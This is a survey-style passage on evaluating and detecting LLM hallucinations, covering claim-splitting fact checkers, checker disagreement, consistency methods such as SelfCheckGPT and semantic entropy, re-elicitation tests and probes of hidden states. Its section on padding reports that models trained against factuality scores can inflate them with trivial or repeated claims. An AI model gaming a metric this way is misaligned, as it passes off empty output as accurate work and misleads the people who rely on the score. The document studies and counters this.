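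All of these methods rely on a model to classify whether one text follows from another. If that model has the attestation bias that McKenna and colleagues found, it might label a popular misconception as supported even when the retrieved passage does not support it. The risk seems greatest when the same model generates and checks the text, or when the two models were trained on largely the same data.

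### Padding an answer with trivial truths

Adding claims that nobody would dispute is an easy way to raise the supported share. Suppose the Curie biography also includes the claims that she existed, was a person, breathed and was famous. Nine of its ten claims are now true, and the score rises from 0.83 to 0.90 even though the date of death is still wrong.

Repetition can also inflate a factuality score. Jiang and colleagues point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They report that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text can easily score over 80% without giving any substantial information, so using such a score as a training reward is risky.

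Their remedy, Core, selects which claims to count before the judging step. It gives each claim c a weight for how informative it is:

weight(c) = −log P(c | obvious facts)

A user or a language model lists the obvious facts for the type of text. For biographies, the list might include "the subject is a person" and "the subject exists". A separate model estimates how probable the claim is given only these facts. "Curie was a person" has a probability close to 1, so its weight is close to 0. If the probability that a person was born in Warsaw is 0.001, the claim that Curie was born there has a weight of 6.9.

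Core then selects claims so that none implies another and their total weight is as high as possible. At least a chosen share of the selected claims must also follow from the original text, because splitting a text into claims sometimes distorts its meaning. In practice, Core drops claims that the obvious facts already imply. It would remove the four additions to the Curie biography, which would return the biography's score to 0.83.

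The weights also prevent a model from raising its score by asserting every possible outcome. "The coin lands heads and tails" splits into "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails". One of these is true, so the usual score is 50%. Core keeps the combined claim instead, because it is far less probable than two independent coin results would be. The combined claim is false, so the score is zero.

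In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, padding could make deliberately corrupted biographies score higher than clean ones, but not when Core selected the claims. Even with Core, precision is an incomplete measure of quality, because a biography with three safe but informative facts would score higher than a detailed one with thirty facts and one mistake. Comparing the two also requires a measure of coverage, such as recall.

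### True claims in a false order

A text can mislead even if every event in it happened. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) illustrates this with a story about Amy. In the true version, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If the story moves the outing before the violence, the outing appears to have provoked it. A checker that judges each event separately accepts both versions.

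To test this, Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, an algorithm shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a fluent story in the new order. The researchers measured the shuffling as the share of event pairs whose order changed. Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events gives 0.1, which they classed as extremely hard to detect. In the easiest category, the share was between 0.8 and 0.9.

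Annotators checked 200 of the false stories. In every category, at least 96% had a different meaning from the original summary, and at least 98% kept its events intact. The researchers also paraphrased the true summaries using devices such as flashbacks, so a checker could not rely only on the order in which a text mentions events.

| Method | Easiest stories (AUROC) | Hardest stories (AUROC) | Average (AUROC) |
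|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 0.688 | 0.586 | 0.642 |
| Qwen3 32B, whole text | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.635 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 0.565 | 0.563 | 0.566 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini, claim by claim | 0.509 | 0.497 | 0.505 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, even though it used GPT-4o-mini, which achieved the best average when given the whole text. Splitting the summaries therefore discarded information that the model could partly use. AlignScore, which keeps sentences whole, scored between the two.

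GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model by late 2026 standards, and a newer one would probably do better with the whole text. But a better judge cannot recover the order of events if the splitter has removed it, so the splitter would have to preserve it in claims such as "Amy went out with John after the breakup". Zheng and colleagues' method, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as the individual facts, and beats existing splitting methods by more than 8%. Even if this means eight percentage points, its AUROC would be only about 0.65.

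### How much the checkers agree

These failures come from texts that researchers designed to fool a checker. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five checkers on more ordinary texts, including summaries, answers to questions and answers based on retrieved documents. The checkers were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three models from the MiniCheck family. The texts came from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets, one of which they split into four for a total of 14. People had marked whether a document supports each claim in these datasets, so the study measures how well the checkers judge faithfulness.

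The two best checkers had similar average balanced accuracy, 77.4% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and 76.2% for GPT-4-turbo. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it flags, so random guessing gives 50%.

Yet the two checkers often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap by dividing the number of claims that both checkers flagged by the number that at least one flagged. For example, if each checker flags 30 claims and 20 of them are the same, the overlap is 20/40, or 50%. The overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. A developer studying a model's errors could therefore see quite different examples depending on which checker they used.

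Equal balanced accuracy can also hide different kinds of mistake. On ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to expert questions, GPT-4-turbo passed 68% of supported claims and flagged 53% of unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had nearly the reverse. This matters when someone uses a checker to estimate how often a model hallucinates. If e is the true share of unsupported claims, the share that the checker flags is

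flagged share = e × (share of unsupported claims flagged) + (1 − e) × (share of supported claims wrongly flagged)

Here are three imaginary checkers, each with a balanced accuracy of 77%, applied to a model that makes unsupported claims 10% of the time.

| Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims flagged | Estimated hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 77% | 28.4% |
| 90% | 64% | 15.4% |
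| 97% | 57% | 8.4% |

The most lenient checker gives the most accurate estimate, although it misses 43% of the unsupported claims. It also wrongly rejects a similar number of supported claims, so the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. They would not cancel out for a model with a much higher error rate.

Godbole and Jia found errors of this size in practice. On one dataset of dialogue summaries, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the remaining room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points and a small MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.2 points, even though the two models had the same balanced accuracy. The errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points when a whole response counted as faithful only if all its claims were.

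The checkers were somewhat better at comparing models. For 26% of the pairs of models, GPT-4-turbo's results differed from the human labels on whether the difference between the two was significant. For Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the figure was 20%. But no checker ranked a model significantly above one that the labels showed was significantly better.

Labelling some examples by hand can reduce the bias. Godbole and Jia adjusted the score at which Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flags a claim until its estimate matched the human labels for one model, then applied the new threshold to five other models. Across four kinds of text, this cut the average error in the estimated rate from 3.0–15.4 percentage points to 1.9–6.0. Correcting the estimate by solving the formula above for e was less reliable, and increased the error on three of the four kinds of text. That correction requires the checker's two rates,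 which are hard to measure on a model that makes few errors.

Human labels can also be wrong. Gharsallah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which researchers re-examined 80 examples where the three best checkers had all contradicted the human label. The label was wrong in 35 of them. Some of the apparent mistakes in Godbole and Jia's study may therefore be correct judgements.

### Copied wording and distant evidence

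The study also identified two biases that affect which errors checkers miss. One is a reliance on shared wording. Suppose a source contains the sentence "The museum opened in April 1912." The false claim "The museum opened in August 1912" shares three of its five pairs of neighbouring words with the source, while the true claim "It received its first visitors in spring 1912" shares none. Godbole and Jia found that checkers tended to pass unsupported claims that shared a lot of wording with the source and to reject supported claims that shared little. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most shared wording.

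A bias towards text that shares words with its source is a weakness in a hallucination check, because a model that summarises a document often copies most of a sentence and gets one detail wrong. The bias also penalises good paraphrases.

The other bias affects claims that combine evidence from distant parts of a document. Checkers that can read only a short text cut the document into chunks, compare the claim with each chunk and keep the highest score. If page 2 of a report names the head of a company and page 40 says the head resigned in May, neither page alone supports the claim that the person named on page 2 resigned in May.

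To isolate the effect of chunking, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and then on chunks of 500 tokens. They looked at claims whose matching word pairs were split across chunks. On eight of 11 datasets, chunking changed the verdict from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of these claims. The opposite change consistently affected less than 5%. Models with long context windows can avoid this problem for a single report, but a check against a library or the web still has to select passages and may miss one that a claim needs.

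### Tracking planted errors

A checker that misjudges some claims can still be useful if it gives lower scores to answers with more errors. Gharsallah and colleagues tested for this using 100 questions and answers from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches with answers typically taken from Wikipedia. They wrote five versions of each answer with the help of a language model. The first was a faithful paraphrase, and each later version kept the previous version's errors and added more.

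For a question about American independence, the second version moved the adoption of the Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August 1776. By the fifth version, the year was 1781, the holiday was unofficial and the colonies had escaped Spanish rule. Two evaluators compared such changes with a human expert's, without knowing which were which. They expressed no overall preference in 82.5% of 80 comparisons, so the artificial errors seem about as suitable for the test as the expert's. However, the evaluators' individual choices agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

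Each checker then scored the 500 answers with the correct answer as a reference. The table gives two correlations between the score and the amount of corruption, and −1 is ideal for both. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line down as corruption increases. Kendall's measures whether the scores put the versions in the right order. Five versions form ten pairs, so a checker that puts one pair in the wrong order gets (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8 for that question.

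| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge scores the whole answer | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Judge scores the whole answer | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Judge scores the whole answer | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Model splits, classifier judges | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Model splits, classifier judges | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |

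The methods that split answers into claims did best. Llama 3.3 is the fairest comparison because it was used in both kinds of method. It did better when it split answers for a separate classifier than when it judged them whole, so the procedure seems to matter as well as the model.

The two tests contain different errors, so this result need not contradict the MontageLie result, although it looks like the reverse. Gharsallah and colleagues changed individual facts, which a claim-by-claim check should be good at catching, while Zheng, Lapata and Pan kept the facts and changed the relations between them. An evaluator who expects both kinds of error could run both kinds of check.

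The test did not include padding with empty phrases such as "the document discusses". Gharsallah and colleagues cite other research in which such padding raised the scores of specialised classifiers, including MiniCheck, while prompted language models were harder to manipulate. A method can therefore respond well to real errors and still be easy to manipulate.

### Catching errors whatever their cause

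A program prompted a language model to insert the planted errors, so they did not come from rare facts, misleading associations or a misfiring familiarity signal. The checkers' scores still fell as the errors accumulated, because a wrong date contradicts a correct reference regardless of how it got into the text. The main strength of checking against sources is that a developer can catch an error without knowing why the model made it. The same check should keep working if the next model makes errors for different reasons.

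Checking a text against sources depends on good evidence. Gharsallah and colleagues gave each checker a correct answer to compare with, so their results show how well the judging step works under favourable conditions. In ordinary use, the retrieval step also has to find a passage that is relevant and true. Full Fact gives the example of a chatbot that cited fake news articles. A checker that retrieved the same articles would find that they support the chatbot's claim.

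*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how Claude summarised a paper that Illingworth had co-written, a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change. The summary said the paper had proved that poetry improves memory by 27%, but the study did not examine memory, and the figure appears nowhere in the paper. Claude may have lacked access to the text or confused it with other research on poetry, but the paper was enough to show that the summary was wrong.

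### Citing a source and using it

Chatbots that search the web often link each claim to a page where readers can check it. Whether the page supports the claim is a separate question from whether the model used the page to produce it. The checkers that Godbole and Jia tested address only the first question.

A model can write a sentence from stored knowledge and then cite a page that happens to agree. Suppose it writes that a museum opened in 1912 and links to the museum's website, which gives the same year. The claim would pass a check against that source. To find out whether the model used the website, a researcher could change the year on the page to 1921 and ask again. If the model still answers 1912 and cites the altered page, it probably relied on stored knowledge the first time as well. If the answer changes to 1921, the page influenced it.

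The attestation bias makes the first outcome plausible. But the models McKenna and colleagues tested did not search the web, so their experiments do not show how often current chatbots cite pages they did not use.

Checking that citations support a model's claims cannot show whether the model used the cited page or wrote from memory and added the link afterwards, as long as the page and the model's stored knowledge agree. A reader who only wants to know what year a museum opened does not need this information if the year is right, but it helps predict the model's future answers. If the page is corrected, a model that writes from memory may go on giving the old year, whereas one that uses the page would give the new one. The second model would also copy any mistakes on the page.

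### People as checkers

Most chatbot answers never go through an automatic check, so readers have to notice errors themselves, which is harder when the writing is good. *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, a Radboud University page about its research, summarises a study in which users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt system that gave correct answers. The equal ratings suggest that, for these users, eloquence made up for the errors.

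A study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar similarly found that users trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Sundar suggests that a conversational answer seems tailored to the user's question. The researchers also found that verification tools can make users more sceptical.

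However, users have to choose to use fact-checking tools. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that people continued to rely on a chatbot even when they had access to such tools. Some participants always checked its answers and others never did, and whether they checked depended on the characteristics of the user. A warmer chatbot made people more likely to agree with incorrect answers.

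Yazan and colleagues also found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate. This may be partly because careful people consult more sources. A second chatbot's answer is weaker evidence than an independent document, since two models trained on similar text can repeat the same misconception.

Illingworth recommends asking for the original source every time, which takes about two minutes. A reader should then open that source instead of judging the answer by how it sounds. The summary containing the invented figure of 27% was well written, and the precise number made it look as if someone had checked it. Illingworth noticed the mistake only because the paper was his own.

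## Checking whether the model's answers are consistent

Often no source is available to check a text against. It is easier to ask the model the same question several times and look for disagreement, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. A consistency check scores this disagreement, on the assumption that a model repeats what it has learned and varies what it invents.

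### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) proposed this kind of check for long answers in *SelfCheckGPT*. It works through any chat interface because it needs neither a database nor the model's internals:

1. The model writes its main answer at temperature 0, a setting that favours the most probable text.
2. It writes 20 more answers to the same prompt at temperature 1, which lets the wording and the content vary.
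3. A language model compares each sentence of the main answer with each of the 20 samples and judges whether the sample supports it. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5.
4. The average of these 20 numbers is the sentence's score.

If a sentence in a biography says that a footballer was born in Leeds and 6 of the 20 samples support this, the sentence scores 14/20, or 0.7.

To test SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. They scored each detection method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, averaged over all thresholds. Random flagging would score 73 out of 100. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, and the best measure based on GPT-3's token probabilities scored 87.5.

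When the researchers replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the score was 93.6, so on this test checking against GPT-3's own samples worked almost as well as checking against Wikipedia. Wikipedia had a clearer advantage on a harder task, finding the entirely false sentences in passages that were not false throughout. On that task, checking against Wikipedia scored 65.3, checking against the samples scored 53.2, and flagging sentences at random scored 29.7.

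The method takes a lot of computation. Checking a passage requires generating 20 extra passages and, at an average of eight sentences per passage, making about 160 judgements. A small classifier that looks for contradictions can replace the language model in the third step, and it did nearly as well, scoring 92.5.

### Semantic entropy

Short answers can differ in wording and still agree. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore group answers by meaning before they measure disagreement. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and GPT-3.5 makes that judgement. The semantic entropy is then

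H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of the answers that fall in a group, and the sum runs over all the groups.

If a model answers a question about a birthday ten times and the answers split 5, 3 and 2 among three dates, their entropy is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609, or about 1.03. Ten different dates would give ln 10, or 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. Ten identical dates give 0, so they pass the check even if the date is wrong.

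This simple version of semantic entropy needs only the text of the answers. The standard version also weights each answer by the probability that the model gave it, but the two perform about equally well. Across 30 combinations of question sets and early open models such as LLaMA 2, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.687 for a simple detector based on hidden states.

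For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the answer into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and ask the model those questions. On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, this method worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

The grouping can separate answers that are both correct. When asked about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the method treated this as disagreement. *Reliability Scales Inversely* uses a version for single claims that has a different weakness. This version sorts 25 new answers by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and takes the entropy of the three groups. The entropy is 0 if all 25 answers support the claim, but it is also 0 if all 25 contradict it. SelfCheckGPT would give the claim the worst possible score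 in the second case.

### Wrong answers that agree

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. They say it does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for example because it has learned a common misconception.

Such errors are not rare. When Kalai and colleagues tested a remedy that checks consistency across only two samples, about a quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave to plain questions were false.

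In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a model's most probable answer a self-consistent error if it is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as it does. In Qwen and Llama models of nine sizes, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. A larger model therefore makes fewer errors, but a consistency check misses a larger share of them.

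Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low figures are almost inevitable because Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for their perfect agreement. These errors have entropy close to zero, while some correct answers vary a little and so get higher entropy scores. A method that does not measure agreement gives stronger evidence that self-consistent errors are harder to detect. Asking the model whether its own answer was true had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.85 on varying errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones.

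Tan and colleagues suggest that these errors come from misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they did not establish the cause. Sun and colleagues' account of overly strong associations could also explain them. The errors tend to be specific to one model. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time, so a second model could catch many of them.

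Another way to check consistency is to change the prompt instead of drawing new samples. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) did this with 16 open models in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. On Med-HALT, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat was right about 35% of the time regardless of the order of the options, but reordering the options changed its choice on about 60% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, most errors stayed the same when the prompt changed.

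One study concludes that hallucination detectors measure consistency rather than correctness. The evidence is clear on TruthfulQA, where all four detectors tested gave significantly different scores to stable and unstable answers, but none did so for right and wrong ones. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. On a benchmark built from Wikipedia, the study's version of SelfCheckGPT separated right answers from wrong ones (p = 0.001) more reliably than stable answers from unstable ones (p = 0.058). How well consistency indicates correctness seems to depend on the questions.

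How often a model's wrong answers agree also depends on whether it reasons before answering, as most leading models now do. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights identical. For both models, on all five benchmarks, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 0.30 to 0.49.

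Agreement between samples is weaker evidence that an answer is right when wrong answers coincide more often. If a model gets a problem right 60% of the time, two samples agree on the right answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both are wrong with probability 0.16. If wrong answers coincide 30% of the time, the samples agree on the same wrong answer with probability 0.048, so an answer they agree on is right 88% of the time. If wrong answers coincide 49% of the time, that probability rises to 0.078, and an answer they agree on is right 82% of the time.

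Reasoning also makes models more accurate. The share of problems that models answered correctly in fewer than half of their samples fell from 37% to 14% on average, which left fewer errors to detect. Althoubi used mathematics and exam questions, and the results may differ for questions that require recalling facts.

Strong agreement among a model's samples can mislead even without a reasoning mode. Ding (2026), cited by Althoubi, found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. When Ding shuffled the answer options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement was probably on an option's position rather than its content. The 48% is approximate because students on a course submitted the runs without recording the exact model versions.

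### The re-elicitation test

Disagreement among a model's answers does not reveal whether the model lacks the fact or has it and fails to use it. Kim and colleagues separate the two with a re-elicitation test. They take a question that the model got wrong and ask it again in other words, with other instructions and with other sampling settings, without adding any hints. The outcome decides the label:

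- The error is a "semantic illusion" if any version of the question gets the right answer.
- It is a "confabulation" if every version gets a wrong answer and the model never expresses doubt.
- It is "expressed uncertainty" if no version gets the right answer but the model expresses doubt at least once.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although they know that it was Noah's ark. A semantic illusion corresponds to a misapplied-knowledge error, and a confabulation to a missing-knowledge error. TrapQA makes a similar distinction by using separate questions about the decisive fact. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, an arbitrary error that may disappear in the next sample, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.

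The test requires knowing the right answer, so it can classify known errors but cannot check a new answer. Its labels also don't correspond to the results of a consistency check. For example, the three birthdays DeepSeek gave would have high semantic entropy, but the test would still label the error as missing knowledge if no rewording of the question produced the true date and the model never hedged.

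### What existing methods catch and correct

Kim and colleagues used these labels to evaluate 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, and asked each method's developers to run it. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B answered questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA without access to documents.

The researchers labelled the errors in two ways. One used three instructions that asked only for an answer, and the other added a fourth that told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table gives the results for the seven methods that estimate uncertainty, including SelfCheckGPT. In each cell, the first figure is without the fourth instruction and the second is with it.

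| | Missing knowledge | Misapplied knowledge | Expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers | 36% → 4% | 62% → 64% | 2% → 32% |
| Average hallucination score (0 to 1) | 0.54 → 0.42 | 0.43 → 0.42 | 0.61 → 0.57 |
| Missed by the detectors | 34.2% → 50.4% | 35.6% → 35.9% | 22.9% → 30.8% |
| Corrected, if flagged | 3.9% → 2.2% | 29.5% → 30.4% | 0.0% → 0.4% |

Allowing the models to answer "I don't know" cut confabulations from 36% to 4% of wrong answers. In most of these cases, the models expressed doubt instead, so they often had some signal that they lacked the answer but did not express it when the prompt required one. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess when nothing rewards them for abstaining.

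The detectors missed an average of 50.4% of the confabulations that remained, but the rate varied widely across methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, about 40 would be confabulations, and the detectors would miss about 20 of them. They would miss about 230 of the 640 misapplied-knowledge errors, which makes these the larger practical problem for the two models tested.

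Kim and colleagues do not count expressed doubt as hallucination, and they also criticise the detectors for giving it their highest scores. This criticism is only partly fair. The detectors saw only the original question, but a single doubtful reply to any other version was enough for the answer to be labelled as doubt. The model may therefore have confidently given a false answer to the original question, and flagging that answer would be useful.

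The difference in correction rates is easier to interpret. The methods corrected about 30% of the misapplied-knowledge errors they flagged, but only 2% to 4% of the missing-knowledge errors. An error is defined as misapplied knowledge if some rewording fixes it, so the comparison could be circular. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods never saw the rewordings or the labels, and that the gap also appears for methods that do not reword anything. That answers the objection that the methods had an unfair advantage, but some gap was still to be expected, because a model that sometimes gets a question right has a chance of doing so after almost any change.

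Methods that supply external knowledge corrected the most missing-knowledge errors, but only about 20% of them. They corrected a larger share of misapplied-knowledge errors, probably because the added text often does not contain the fact the model is missing. A document about a scientist's career, for example, may not give the scientist's birthday.

### How researchers define hallucination

To find out how often others make these distinctions, Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text models from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title. Of these, 40% define hallucination as any factual error, 35% as a confident or plausible error, 21% as unfaithfulness to a source and 4% as inconsistency within a response. About 15% of the papers met the audit's criteria for definition and use of uncertainty and also concluded that a model needs outside knowledge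 or retraining. In most of those papers, the researchers had not tested whether rewording the question would fix the errors, so they may have been supplying facts that the models already had.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before showing them the new categories. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. When asked which distinctions matter most, 19 chose whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies it, and 18 chose where the error originates. The sample is small, and people with firm views on definitions may have been more likely to reply.

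### How far to trust the labels

The label "missing knowledge" is always provisional, because the model may still answer correctly when the question is reworded again. The error then counts as misapplied knowledge, and no further rewording can change it back. As Kim and colleagues added rewordings, 18% to 24% of apparent confabulations changed label in this way. The labels then settled, and ten rewordings gave largely the same results as 30. This suggests that more rewordings of the same kind would change little, but a quite different context might still get the model to state the fact.

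The test can also make the opposite mistake, because it counts a single lucky guess as knowledge. The full design combines 30 rewordings, three instructions and five sampling settings, which makes 450 attempts. If a model picked a random birthday each time, it would hit the right one at least once with probability 1 − (364/365)^450, or 71%. Real models repeat some guesses more often than others, so the true risk is lower. Kim and colleagues recommend a shorter procedure, with about ten rewordings and little or no randomness in sampling. This also makes a lucky guess much less likely, since ten random guesses would include the right birthday only 2.7% of the time.

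A birthday has 365 possible answers, but many questions have far fewer plausible ones, so a random guess is more likely to be right. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama 13%. A model that picked at random among six plausible candidates would also be right 17% of the time. These low percentages don't settle whether the models have knowledge that they apply inconsistently or are sometimes right by chance. Kim and colleagues take the first view. Ganesh and colleagues would take the second, since they treat an answer that depends heavily on the prompt as unreliable even when it is right.

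A stricter test for knowledge reduces the role of luck. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) drew the same distinction in an earlier study, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They counted a fact as known only if the model got it right in all six attempts, and as missing only if it failed in all six. A model choosing at random among six candidates would get all six attempts right in about one in 47,000 tests.

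After changes to the prompts, such as added typing errors or a few wrong answers to other questions, the models got 4% to 24% of the known facts wrong. Even a request to be factual and precise could cause such errors. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after such a request. A further instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, but only 1% to 3% of the errors caused by missing knowledge.

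This evidence for the distinction depends less on lucky guesses. But Simhi and colleagues had provoked the errors by changing the prompt, so changing it again was a promising way to fix them. They also excluded every fact that a model got right only some of the time, and most of Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions seem to involve such facts.

In both studies, the main experiments used models with at most 12 billion parameters. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it in the article. To count it as known, they also required the model to answer four ordinary questions about it correctly, two of them reversed. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played its first gig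 at the Boardwalk club, but not which band played its first gig there. The model attempted each question eight times, and more than half of its gradable answers had to be right.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not reliably recall 25% to 33%. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. The most capable models stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often, and the gap often exceeded 25 percentage points. Many errors that look like missing knowledge may therefore be failures of recall.

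The re-elicitation test could still label such an error as missing knowledge, because it leaves out the extra context a passage provides. The passage may also make some facts easier to guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude such facts. Developers tend to include Wikipedia in their training data, so a birthday that appears only in one local obituary is much more likely to be missing altogether.

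## Reading errors from a model's internal states

A consistency check misses a wrong answer that a model repeats in every sample. The wording of such an answer doesn't reveal the error, but the model's hidden states might. If those states differ when the model writes a falsehood, a probe could detect the difference from a single answer, without extra samples or a source to check against. Probes detect many errors this way, and they work best when the model has little to recall about the subject. Some of their highest published scores, however, may reflect shortcuts in the test data more than signs of error in the hidden states.

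### From true statements to a model's own errors

The hope got a memorable title in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). The method in that paper, SAPLMA, starts from statements already marked true or false. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how the training works:

1. A language model with 32 layers reads each statement, and the researchers record a hidden state from one layer. They tried layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32.
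2. They train a small neural network, with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, to turn that hidden state into a score between 0 and 1 for truth.
3. They train on five topics and test on a sixth, so a network that has only learned facts about cities, say, will fail on animals.

Most of these statements did not come from the model that read them. A successful probe therefore shows that hidden states differ between true and false text, which is a weaker result than the paper's title suggests. Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, later ran SAPLMA on hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B. It classified about 90% of the true-or-false statements correctly, but only 73% and 74% of the items in two collections of model-written text. GPT-4o scored 91%, 76% and 70% on the same three sets when asked for a verdict, so probing a small model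 worked about as well as asking a much larger one.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to detect errors in a model's own free replies to questions with known answers. The results depended heavily on which token the probe read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the most useful hidden state is at "Hartford", because the rest of the sentence could follow a right or a wrong answer. On trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token to the answer raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 for Mistral 7B. The best measure that used only the model's output scores reached 0.75. For Llama 3 8B, the probe's advantage over output scores was much smaller, 0.83 against 0.79.

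Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. The probes recognised questions that drew many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but those on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.67. The errors that a consistency check is most likely to miss were therefore also among the hardest to recognise from hidden states.

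In another test, using a probe to choose the final answer from the 30 samples raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases where the model had shown no preference for the right answer. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode the correct answer and still give a wrong one. But the probe was trained on labelled examples to recognise which hidden states go with right answers. Its success shows that the information can be extracted, but not whether the model itself can use it.

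### Errors that resemble correct recall

Repeated errors may be hard to detect because the model produces them in the same way as correct answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge about the subject, regardless of whether its answer is correct.

Suppose a model has learned a strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago. That association can produce both the true sentence "Barack Obama worked in Chicago" and the false one "Barack Obama was born in Chicago". If the model completes both sentences by the same route, its hidden states may look much the same. But when the model has learned nothing about a person and fills in a likely city, it has hardly anything to recall, and a probe might detect that.

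To test this, Cheang and colleagues took people from Wikidata and wrote 12,293 queries about their fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, each in the form of an unfinished sentence. LLaMA-3-8B completed 3,506 correctly. The researchers then sorted the 8,787 errors with an experiment. They ran the model again with attention from the person's name blocked, so that later tokens could not draw on it, and measured how far the probabilities of the next token moved. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original probabilities P and the new ones Q:

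JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

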